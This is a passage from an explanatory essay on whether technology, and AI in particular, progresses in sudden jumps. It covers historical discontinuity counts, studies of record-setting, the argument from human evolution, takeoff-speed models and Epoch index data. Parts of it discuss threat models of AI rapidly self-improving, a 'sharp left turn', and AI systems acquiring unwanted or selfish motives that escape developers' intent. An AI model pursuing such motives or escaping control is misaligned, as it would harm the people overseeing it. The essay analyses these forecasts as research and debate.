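output = 10,000 / (2000 − year)

passes through 100 in 1900 and 200 in 1950, just like the other two trends. It reaches 800 in the middle of 1987, so the machine of 1960 is now only 27.5 years early, compared with 90 on the exponential and 290 on the straight line. In fact, no machine built in 1960 could be more than 40 years early, because the curve predicts infinite output in 2000. The hyperbola for warships reached infinity in the late 1860s, about a decade after the *Great Eastern*, so no ship of her time could have been much further ahead of it.

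This is a weak reason to say that ship size never jumped. A hyperbola fits the warships well up to that point, but using it to predict the following decades would have given terrible results. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. She lost money for years as a passenger ship, and apparently never filled her holds, before new owners used her to lay the second telegraph cable. Brunel had shown that shipbuilders could build a ship that large, but there was no demand for one.

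A flexible enough curve will pass close to almost any past record, so finding one that removes the jumps is not enough to show that there were none. A fairer test is whether a forecaster at the time had a good reason to choose the curve, and whether it kept predicting well afterwards. The hyperbola for ships fails this test because its later predictions were poor.

### How far to trust the count

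To find jumps, AI Impacts gathered around 90 suggestions, partly by offering a reward, and chose cases that seemed likely to be discontinuous and had usable data. The group therefore calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. A random sample of technologies would probably give a rate below 0.1 percent a year, but how far below is unknown.

Poor early data can make a trend seem to jump when it didn't. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each seem to be more than 1,000 years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts may not have found the machines that came before them. Columbus's second voyage shows up as a discontinuity of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but the earlier record consists almost entirely of his first voyage, which was slow because he didn't know where he was going. AI Impacts did not count either case as robust. The group may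 also have missed some jumps, because it studied some trends for only part of their history.

The average rate of discontinuities also depends on how the trends are combined. When AI Impacts pooled the years of all its trends, the rate was only about 0.02 percent a year, because a few series include thousands of early years with very little data. The figure of 0.1 percent comes from averaging the rates of the individual trends, which gives a short modern series as much weight as one that goes back to the Stone Age.

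The choice of measure is a more serious problem. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message. A ship took more than a week, but it would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015 on a measure that combines the amount of information with the distance it travels. The group left out measures that someone could have invented just to show a jump, but that still leaves many to choose from.

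AI Impacts separated particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job. Eleven of the 16 product features had a large discontinuity, and none of the six measures of overall performance did. This supports the idea that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest, as does the long series of small improvements during the competition for the Blue Riband. But six trends are very few, and overall performance is harder to measure, so some jumps may have escaped notice.

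Grace expected more work to correct many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three. That seems reasonable for these 38 trends. The events show that century-sized jumps happen, and the cases of flight and missiles show how they can happen. The percentages are much less reliable for estimating how likely a technology outside the sample is to jump ahead of its trend.

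### Breakthroughs and dominant designs

Economists and management scholars have studied sudden advances for longer, mostly inside single industries. In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman examined cement and glass makers over nearly a century, as well as minicomputer makers. They defined a discontinuity as an innovation that greatly improves an industry's best combination of price and performance, and described a cycle that follows it.

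A breakthrough sets off an "era of ferment", in which firms try many versions of the new technology while the old one often improves in response. Eventually most of the industry settles on one version, the dominant design. Firms then make small improvements to it until another breakthrough starts the cycle again. In the industries studied, the breakthrough never became the dominant design in its original form, and the dominant design always performed below the best available at the time.

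Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress came during the eras of ferment. This gives a reason for the link Grace noticed between jumps and faster growth. The first version of a new technology leaves many obvious improvements to make, and many firms are looking for them at once. But the study covers only three industries and doesn't measure how many years ahead of the old trend each breakthrough was.

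### Records in 6.8 million attempts

Two studies from 2026 use far more data and count much smaller advances. For *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) collected more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks, including finding better superconductors, working out protein structures, improving AI programs and driving faster laps in Formula 1. About 85 percent of the attempts come from Kaggle, a website that runs data science competitions. Yin and Wang put the attempts at each task in order and marked every one that beat the previous best.

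Three patterns appear in all nine data sets. The waits between records vary enormously, so most attempts fall within a few very long periods without a record. Records also cluster, because waits of similar length tend to follow one another. The total number of records grows more slowly than the number of attempts, but faster than it would by luck alone.

If luck alone determines the results, every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the last of n attempts has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. The expected number of records is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on to 1/n, which is about 7 after a thousand attempts and 14 after a million. At the other extreme, if each attempt has a fixed chance of setting a record, the expected number of records grows in proportion to the number of attempts. The real totals fall between these two extremes.

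To explain the patterns, Yin and Wang model a solution as many components, each with its own score. An inventor sometimes makes a radical reset, which replaces every component at random. Otherwise the inventor makes an incremental refinement, which replaces just one component of the best existing solution. If the new version scores higher, the solution sets a record and the inventor moves on to the next component. If not, the inventor tries another replacement for the same component.

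This produces bursts because a new component is easy to improve at first. Its second version has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, so several records can come in quick succession. After 1,000 attempts, the next has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting a record. In the model, however long a wait has lasted, there is a roughly even chance that it will last at least that long again. The next record will therefore probably come much sooner after a wait of 10 attempts than after a wait of 1,000.

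The clustering makes progress somewhat predictable in the short run but very unpredictable in the long run. If records came independently, tasks with an average of 100 records would typically have between 90 and 110, and the percentage difference would shrink as records accumulated. In Yin and Wang's data, the typical difference grows almost in proportion to the average, with some tasks getting ahead early and staying ahead while others stall.

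The model also predicts that refinement is faster when everyone can see the best solution. In a series of programming contests, competitors set about 2.3 times as many records during periods when they could see each other's work as during equally long periods when they couldn't.

The evidence for refinement is better than the evidence for radical resets. Yin and Wang call the interplay between the two the key driver of progress, but they also show that their main predictions hold for almost any mix of the two, even if every attempt is a refinement. We therefore can't tell from the three patterns how much radical resets contribute, or whether they are needed at all.

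### A catalogue of electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong measured advances by calendar year instead of by attempt. They combined the catalogues of two large distributors into about 1.74 million records of electronic components, and tracked the performance of roughly the best 1 percent of products. A year counted as an advance if that performance improved by more than about 26 percent. In a sample of 29 measures, 49 of the 63 episodes lasted a single year, which is the 77.8 percent mentioned earlier. Over the three years starting with an advance, an average of 79 percent of the improvement came in the first year.

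The researchers then tried to predict the advances in a larger set of 204 measures. A simple model used only the history of the frontier, such as its recent growth and the time since the last advance. A second model added 20 facts about the market, including how many products were on sale, how they were changing and how strongly manufacturers competed. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the second model gave an average chance of about 35 percent, an advance followed only 10 percent of the time.

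Even very detailed data on the products on sale gave no useful warning of the next burst. Markets may still influence when advances come. The catalogues contain no prices or sales, so the model had no information about which improvements customers would pay for.

### Why so many bursts make so few century-sized jumps

The two studies of 2026 describe progress as bursts separated by long waits, while AI Impacts found very few jumps of a century or more. These findings are compatible because they concern different sizes of advance. Yin and Wang count every record, however small the improvement. M'Hamdi and Jeong require an improvement of 26 percent, which is only about 3.3 years of progress for a component whose performance normally doubles every ten years. If the component improves that much in one year, it is 2.3 years ahead of its trend.

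A technology can also advance in bursts without jumping ahead of its trend, because the waits offset the bursts. Suppose a record rises by 20 percent every tenth year and stays the same in between. The yearly figures will show long stasis and sudden change, but each burst brings ten years' worth of progress after ten years, so there is no discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. If one burst came five years early, the discontinuity would be five years. To jump a century ahead, the technology would need 11 bursts at once, which would multiply its performance by more than seven.

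Bursts of ordinary size rarely pile up like that. Most of the century-sized jumps in AI Impacts' list happened instead when a technology developed for other purposes, such as the telegraph, the aircraft or the missile, entered a competition that ships or aircraft had dominated. Yin and Wang's data are less suited to showing this kind of jump because they follow each task separately. For instance, they divide superconductors into 33 chemical families, so a switch from metal alloys to ceramics would not normally appear as a record in either family. A forecaster who studies only past records within one family could therefore learn to expect its small bursts and still miss the arrival of a better family.

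## The argument from human evolution to a jump in AI

Humans are probably the most dramatic example of a newcomer overtaking established competitors. Seven million years ago our ancestors were unremarkable African apes, and people now largely decide which other large animals survive. Some researchers argue that AI could make a similar jump. Their argument has four premises:

1. Humans separated from the other apes recently, and with modest biological change.
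2. The gain in practical power was enormous.
3. Natural selection had been favouring that kind of power all along, so the gain shows that small improvements in intelligence can bring very large returns.
4. AI development resembles evolution in this respect.

If all four are true, AI may pass quickly from weak to far beyond human ability, which researchers call takeoff. Progress would then depart from its past trend, but this doesn't require large steps, since a series of small changes to an ape's brain could have produced the jump in human power.

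### What the proponents say

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a detailed version of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. How far this goes depends on the returns to each improvement. If each one makes possible k further improvements of the same size, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The process levels off at twice the original gain if k is 0.5, and at ten times if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, it continues until something else stops it.

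Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about these returns. If intelligence had become ten times harder to improve at each stage, the later stages should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. He estimates that it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained upright ape, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. He concedes that these are just three named points in the fossil record, but he thinks that brain size, tools and campfires also show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

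He makes a cleverer argument from energy. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he infers that better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more worth having. This resembles the Jevons paradox in economics, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting.

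Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it cannot plan and loses most helpful mutations by chance. Yudkowsky expects engineers, who can plan, to do better. He also expects an AI that works on its own design to improve faster as it becomes more capable, whereas hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) could not redesign their own brains.

In this version, brains improved fairly smoothly, and the sudden change comes from the AI improving itself. That would be an acceleration, with or without a discontinuity. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, relies more directly on the jump in human power. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", when AI systems start working very well in fields far from their training. He notes that humans "sharply kinked" the record for life on Earth in airspeed, altitude and cargo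 capacity, though they had not evolved for any of these and could not rewrite their own brains. He thinks many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about accurate thinking, so a system that learns those lessons will improve in many fields at once.

Soares adds that good behaviour learned in training will not carry over along with the new abilities. Natural selection favoured apes that had many offspring, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use condoms. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses evolution largely to argue that developers won't get the motives they train for. Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* criticizes one of the book's central arguments, and it is also about what AIs would want. An AI could acquire unwanted motives whether its abilities grew gradually or suddenly, so that dispute can't settle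 whether there will be a jump.

### How much the brain changed

Hominins go back about 7 million years, roughly 1 percent of the history of animals. If the last common ancestor with chimpanzees had a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, as chimpanzees do, hominin brains have since grown by a factor of 3.4, to about 1,350. The rate was 0.17 darwins, less than a third of the rate at which one group of baleen whales gained mass over a similar period. This growth was unusual for a brain but quite ordinary as a change in the size of a body part.

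In 2024, Thomas Püschel and colleagues published an analysis of hominin brain size that separated growth within species from differences between species. They found that brains grew relative to body size within individual species, and that this growth accounted for the overall increase. The remaining differences between species correlated with body size but not with when the species lived. Growth within species was faster in more recent lineages.

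So hominin brains don't seem to have followed the pattern Eldredge and Gould would have expected, staying the same size for long periods and then growing suddenly when a new species appeared. The finding depends somewhat on how palaeontologists sort skulls into species, because one name may cover several species. But it fits Yudkowsky's picture of steady or slightly accelerating growth better than it fits one sudden change.

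The acceleration doesn't show that intelligence became easier to improve. As Yudkowsky points out, selection on brains probably became stronger as hominins came to compete by cleverness. Stronger selection would produce the same curve even if a given amount of selection kept yielding the same improvement.

Skulls also show a brain's size but very little of its wiring, where Yudkowsky thinks most of the improvement took place. On the Indonesian island of Flores, archaeologists have found stone tools alongside the remains of a hominin with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's. The wiring could have changed much more abruptly than the size, and there is no fossil record of those changes.

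The change looks more sudden than it was because every species between living humans and living apes is extinct. Yudkowsky argues that if returns had been diminishing, other species should have nearly caught up by now. But a hundred thousand years ago there were close competitors, including Denisovans and Neanderthals, whose brains were at least as large as ours. They later died out, though people still carry some of their DNA. Why they died out is a separate question from how hard it was for a second species to become that intelligent.

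Humans separated from other apes recently and with modest biological change, if "recently" means within a few million years and "modest" refers to the size and general layout of the brain. But that change looks gradual, so any jump must have been in the power it gave humans.

### When the power arrived

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. For nearly 290,000 of those years, the species had no farms and probably never numbered more than a few million. Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine* that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. Almost all of the growth in that share came after farming began, when human brains were no larger than they had been tens of thousands of years earlier. The immediate cause of the growth was the accumulation of culture.

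Soares's examples show the difference in timescale. On a graph of the past hundred million years, the rise in airspeed is a vertical line. A graph of the past few centuries shows a more gradual rise. People first left the ground in balloons in 1783, and in 1903 the Wright brothers' Flyer was still slower than a racing pigeon. Airspeed then rose fairly smoothly for half a century, so people at the time had plenty of warning that aircraft were about to overtake birds.

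The argument includes no rule for choosing which of these timescales to apply to AI. The 12,000 years since farming began are about 0.17 percent of the time since hominins split from chimpanzees, and the same share of the 70 years since AI became a field of research is about six weeks. But 12,000 years are also about 480 human generations, and 480 generations of AI models, at one a year, would take nearly five centuries. Both calculations are based on the human case, and neither is a good forecast.

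Yudkowsky replies that it is a mistake to credit culture instead of brains. He suggests that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly between brains. Writing and science require both a capable brain and a way to accumulate knowledge, so one cannot divide the credit for the Moon landing between them.

This is true but incomplete, because some of the human brain's advantage seems to be specifically for learning from others. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but roughly twice as well on social problems, such as copying a solution or following a hint. Older children do far better than the apes at everything, but by then they have had years of teaching.

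If the human jump came mainly from crossing a threshold in communication, AI may not be able to repeat it, because AI systems already start with the knowledge that people have written down. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just crossed this threshold, since they still can't copy a skill perfectly or duplicate their best scientists, and an AI might do both. He concedes that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little may matter much more than going from a little to a lot. He is more sceptical that no important thresholds remain for AI to cross. His scepticism seems fair, but it doesn't show where the next threshold is or how much AI would gain by crossing it.

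### What natural selection favoured

The argument also assumes that natural selection had been favouring technological power before humans acquired it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, rejected this in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), writing that "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". Selection made chimpanzees good at finding food, avoiding leopards and getting on with other chimpanzees. Making technology and accumulating culture are different enough from these tasks that simple changes might have greatly improved chimpanzees' ability to do them long before selection would have favoured those changes.

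Suppose a farmer chooses hens by their plumage for fifty years and then starts choosing them by how many eggs they lay. Egg production will rise suddenly, even though it was never hard to improve. A historian who looked only at the egg count might conclude that the hens had crossed a critical threshold. Christiano thinks people make the same mistake when they infer steep returns from the human jump. Unlike evolution, AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so he expects them to build systems that are a little worse than humans, and already valuable, before they build systems that are much better.

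Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He gave a 50 percent chance to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance to the claim that people will keep finding all the simple, powerful changes to AI.

Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 40 percent probability to the first, that simple culture is not much use to a species until its other abilities are good enough. He gave 45 percent to the second, that simple culture would have been useful but selection failed to produce it, because speech helps nobody without a listener and listeners may not be able to trust speakers. He gave the remaining 15 percent to the third, that the necessary mental skills are complicated and hard to evolve. Only the second explanation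 fits Christiano's reply well.

Simple arithmetic shows how culture could become useful rather suddenly. If each learner has a chance p of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) holders, counting its inventor, the same formula as for Yudkowsky's chain of improvements. At 90 percent a skill lasts for an average of 10 holders, at 95 percent for 20, and at 99 percent for 100. The benefits of culture would therefore grow faster and faster in a species whose memory and attention improved steadily. If this happened, the jump would have occurred even if selection had favoured culture from the beginning.

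But the formula describes a single skill, and some skills are harder to pass on than others. A species might be able to pass on the use of a digging stick long before it could pass on boat-building, so the number of skills it keeps could grow smoothly even though each one becomes reliable rather abruptly. The formula therefore makes a fast rise plausible but doesn't show that the rise had to be a jump.

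Ngo's doubts about people have more direct consequences for AI. He points out that researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Computing power becomes cheaper every year, so an idea that works better with more of it will have a larger effect if it is found later. Developers also design only the general features of a neural network, and an automatic training process sets the details. They may therefore fail to notice which abilities they are missing, or may train for easily measured tasks and get other abilities as an unplanned result, much as natural selection did.

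If Christiano's reply needed both of Ngo's claims, and they were independent, it would have only a 15 percent chance of being right. Ngo didn't draw that conclusion. He called his numbers very rough and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. The claim he gave 30 percent is also stronger than the reply needs. Progress could be fairly smooth even if developers overlooked many simple improvements, as long as they kept selecting for usefulness and no single omission mattered too much.

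Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in a series of online conversations in late 2021. One of them, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), begins with Yudkowsky's running commentary on *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming that everybody knows the route to powerful AI and that investors have already paid for every profitable step. He expected most people to miss some important ideas, so a group that found one could move far ahead. Christiano answered that technology generally takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards generally attract more people to do it. The Wright brothers could get ahead with a small workshop partly because so few others were seriously trying to build an aeroplane.

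Christiano's reply weakens the inference from the human jump to a jump in AI, because nobody can show that selection favoured technology before humans had it. Whether AI will avoid a similar jump then depends on how efficiently companies and researchers look for improvements, and comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't help answer that question.

### The learning that evolution threw away

The AI researcher Quintin Pope went further, arguing in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human jump has no bearing on AI. His argument starts from the fact that natural selection adjusts a population's genes about once a generation, while brains learn all the time. If a person learned one thing per second, a generation of 25 years would contain nearly 800 million steps of learning for each step of selection.

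In most animals, almost all of this learning is lost when the learner dies. Once humans could teach each other well, each generation could start from what the last had learned, and human abilities grew far faster than genes could change. Pope describes this as exploiting an enormous inefficiency, which could happen only once. AI training stores what a model learns directly in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers can copy these exactly. Pope therefore sees no comparable inefficiency for AI to exploit.

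The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He compared humans who worked out how to teach other humans with AIs that help to design AIs or look for new training data. He also thought it "quite a leap" to discard evolution as evidence altogether. He argued that, by that standard, people would have to give up most historical comparisons, because the mechanism is never exactly the same.

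Pope replied to Mowshowitz that two cases can look alike and have entirely different causes. He had imagined a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing about their own prospects from its record. Pope accepts that AI progress might speed up if AI contributes to AI research or improves its own training data, but he thinks people should argue for this from facts about AI, without appealing to evolution.

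Pope is right to ask for the mechanism, and his account explains why human abilities could rise so much faster than human brains changed. But he overstates the contrast between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast learn from each other to crack nuts with stones, and archaeologists have found stones that chimpanzees there used for this about 4,300 years ago. The technique seems to have changed very little since. So passing on learned skills is not enough to produce a jump, and biologists still disagree about what else human culture needed.

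AI also has a bottleneck somewhat like the one Pope describes. What a model learns during a task is normally lost when the task ends, unless somebody saves it or uses it to train the next model. Developers already do both, so this learning may accumulate gradually, without a sudden jump. How much more AI could gain from saving this learning probably depends on how long AI systems work and learn on their own. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in a revised version of the analogy. He traces part of the wider disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI.

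### Breeding instead of natural selection

AI development also differs from human evolution in that people direct it. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make this point in reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued that natural selection will make AIs selfish. They accept that AI can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but compare it to domesticated animals because people control which systems have successors. For example, people developed GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself.

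People can direct an evolutionary process by choosing which changes to try and which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the choice of what to keep matters more. Dog breeders can work with random mutations and still get gentle dogs, because they don't let aggressive ones breed. But breeders have also produced fighting dogs when they wanted them, so a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe.

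Boudry and Friederich's paper is about selfishness, but it bears on the argument for a jump in two opposite ways. People select AI for usefulness, so the relevant ability is less likely to go unselected for a long time than it was in apes, which supports Christiano. But people who understand a design can also replace large parts of it at once, and Boudry and Friederich expect AI to evolve in larger leaps than organisms do.

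Yudkowsky also uses the difference between breeding and engineering to argue that every stage of intelligence should be easier for engineers to build than it was for natural selection to produce. Selection took hundreds of millions of years to reach *Homo erectus* and less than 2 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*, so he would be astonished if engineers needed 80 years for the first stage and another 90 for the second. Because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, he expects the last stage to be like adding icing to a cake.

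The argument assumes that engineers build abilities in the same order as evolution, but they have not. Computers could do arithmetic far better than any person decades before they could recognise a cat, and language models could write essays before robots could reliably clear a table. If AI does not pass through a stage like *Homo erectus*, we can't infer from the short distance between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* how much work remains at any given point. Yudkowsky allows that the difficulty curves for evolution and engineering could have different shapes, though he thinks they are unlikely to differ in this way.

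### AI Impacts' other reasons for a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviewed the argument from evolution alongside other reasons to expect a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. It found none of these arguments convincing, but called the matter an open question.

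AI Impacts largely agrees with Christiano about evolution. Humans are vastly better than other apes at science and technology, but selection favoured individuals who could survive and get on with others in the short term, and it is unclear that early humans were so much better at that. AI Impacts suggests that if someone had selected for human-like success, chimpanzee-sized brains might have produced something human-like but somewhat less capable. The group would take the argument more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at mental abilities that selection had always favoured. The table lists its other proposed reasons.

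| Reason | How it might cause a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain size | Somewhat bigger brains seem to bring much more ability, so more hardware might too | Developers would already be using that much hardware if it paid so well |
| Self-improvement | Better AI speeds up AI research | Feedback loops are common but rarely come to dominate |
| One algorithm | A single simple discovery might supply most of intelligence | People have discovered many simple things, and jumps are still rare |
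| Cheap copies | The owner of one good system can soon run a vast number | The copies replace software that is only slightly worse |
| High starting point | The first system of a new kind might already be very powerful | An important new ability would also cause a jump in some older, broader measure |
| AlphaZero | One program mastered several board games, which may have been a jump | AI Impacts had not checked, and one case would say little about others |
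| Uneven skills | A system that matches people at everything will far exceed them at something | People can use machines for part of a job before machines can do all of it |
| Payoff thresholds | Smooth technical progress may suddenly become useful | Developers will spend more to reach a valuable threshold early |
| Competition with people | AI slightly better than people may be worth far more than AI slightly worse | People and tasks vary too much for a single threshold |

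The reply about copying is persuasive. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in a day, but those computers already have a player that is nearly as good. Copying can therefore make an existing jump larger, but it can't easily create one. The reply about self-improvement is weaker. Most feedback loops stay small, which is a reason to doubt that AI self-improvement will cause a jump, but we can't tell from them whether Yudkowsky's k is above or below 1 for AI research.

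AI Impacts uses guns to illustrate its reply on payoff thresholds. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The speed of bullets may jump, but the new gun costs so much that buyers get little sudden benefit.

This reasoning holds only if spending more money can bring the improvement sooner. The *Daily Mail*'s prize for a transatlantic flight went unclaimed for six years because no aircraft could yet carry enough fuel. AI Impacts also wrote its assessment before it finished counting past jumps, and the finished count makes thresholds seem a more realistic cause of jumps than AI Impacts had judged them to be.

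Several of the other replies also rest on the rarity of jumps. If many technologies share a feature, and technologies seldom jump, then that feature seldom causes jumps. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves open whether AI is an ordinary technology. The argument from evolution matters to its proponents because human evolution, the only known case in which general intelligence appeared, seems a better comparison for AI than other technologies.

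### What a single case can establish

Human evolution shows that a large jump in power is possible. Blind natural selection produced one within a few million years, while the brain grew less than fourfold. As Yudkowsky points out, this refutes the claim that every modest gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware. It also shows that a fairly smooth change in the brain can be followed by an enormous change in what a species can do. Anyone who rules out a jump in AI on principle has to explain why humans are an exception.

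The argument from human evolution can't show how likely a jump is, because it rests on a single case and the people studying that case are its product. Whether some animal eventually makes the jump to technology on one planet in two or one in a billion, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it happened. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this bias complicates judging from our own existence how hard it is to produce human intelligence.

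Looking at other animals partly avoids the problem, because people could have existed whether or not crows and octopuses were clever. Good memory and problem-solving evolved separately in several distant lineages, so these abilities can't be extremely hard to evolve. But none of those lineages built a technological civilisation, and neither did elephants, which have about three times as many neurons as humans, though mostly in the part of the brain that coordinates movement. Evidently, not every intelligent animal can get large gains from a slightly better brain.

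Even a reliable figure for animals would not apply directly to AI. Someone who thinks the human jump came from better brains will watch for improvements in how AI systems learn, while someone who credits culture will watch for systems that accumulate and share what they find out. Someone who agrees with Christiano will ask whether developers have neglected a valuable ability. The history of apes fits all three explanations, so choosing among them for AI requires measuring AI systems.

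## Whether AI progress has jumped so far, and what that means for forecasts

Researchers have measured AI systems for long enough to test whether progress has jumped ahead of its trend, accelerated, or both. Progress can be extremely fast without doing either. If bacteria have been doubling every hour, the next doubling may add an enormous number of them and still be on trend.

By 2020, Grace and her colleagues had checked two AI records and found no large jump in either. AlexNet, a neural network that made image recognition much more accurate in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its annual contest. Chess programs had improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stood out on the graph. Today's language models came later and have improved much faster.

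### Smooth growth can become very fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified AI takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts lists these categories alongside a test from Christiano, who calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

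Output has to grow by 19 percent a year to double in four years. It now grows by about 3 percent and takes more than 20 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be an economic upheaval. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* criticizes the name for suggesting a long wait, when Christiano mainly meant that growth would be smooth. A smooth takeoff could well finish sooner than an abrupt one.

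A simple equation shows how smooth growth can become extremely fast. Let A be the level of output, or of AI capability, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^(1+a)

The constant k sets the speed at the start. If a is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If a is above zero, a higher level also raises the percentage growth rate, and each doubling takes only 2^(−a) times as long as the one before. Starting from A₀, the solution is

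A = A₀ / (1 − akA₀^a t)^(1/a)

The denominator of this fraction reaches zero at a definite date, when A becomes infinite. Real growth would hit some limit first, but until then the curve has no jumps. Each curve in the table starts with a doubling that takes four years.

| a | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years until a one-year doubling begins | Years until the curve reaches infinity |
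| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 87% | 23.2 | 30.9 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 10.2 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.4 | 4.6 |

By Christiano's test, the curves with *a* up to 2 are slow takeoffs. The curve with *a* = 3 is fast, because its one-year doubling begins before the four-year doubling ends. All five curves are equally smooth, so the test measures how sharply growth accelerates, not whether it jumps.

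World output may also show the change very late, even if the part of the economy driven by AI grows at a constant rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into that part and everything else. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 percent of output and triples every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent. Total output then grows by 3.2 percent in the first year, 4.7 percent in the third, 37 percent in the sixth and 129 percent in the eighth. This counts as a slow takeoff, but only just, because the first four-year doubling of output ends about two months before the first one-year doubling begins. If the AI part grows tenfold a year instead, output grows by 12 percent in the second year and 80 percent in the third, and a one-year doubling begins without any four-year doubling before it.

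The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, where he notes that Mount Everest is continuous too, but still dangerously steep. He was reviewing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Growth in the model is continuous throughout, but the dates depend on assumptions that nobody has been able to test.

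### A small jump in 2024 and a lasting acceleration

The best long record of general AI ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles. The index combines more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model, according to Globaia, a site that charts the data. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

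In the scores behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 held the record at 125.8 in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June 2024, a gain of about 3.3 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Of these, o1-preview scored 135.9 and o1-mini scored 136.6.

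At 3.3 points a year, going from 130.0 to 136.6 should have taken two years. It took less than three months, so o1-mini was about 1.8 years ahead of the trend line. The same calculation puts o1-preview about a year and a half ahead. AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as moderate only if it is at least ten years ahead, so these jumps are tiny by that standard, though a year and a half is a long time for people who work on AI.

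The size of the jump depends heavily on the earlier pace of progress. The line from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on only two models. Epoch AI puts the pace of non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the record rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. The table shows o1-mini's lead, measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at each of these rates.

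| Assumed pace | Points a year | Lead of o1-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 21 months |
| Non-reasoning models | 6 | 10 months |
| Record before April 2024 | 8 | 7 months |
| Record after April 2024 | 15 | 2 to 3 months |

The score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so at the slowest pace in the table, the lead could be anywhere from 8 to 26 months.

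Since the reasoning models arrived, the record has risen by about 14 points a year in a fairly straight line. If they had brought only a jump, progress would have returned to its old pace. The highest of the three estimates of that pace is 8 points a year. Even on that estimate, the acceleration has added 6 points a year to o1-mini's 4.8-point lead over the trend, so within ten months it had contributed more than the jump.

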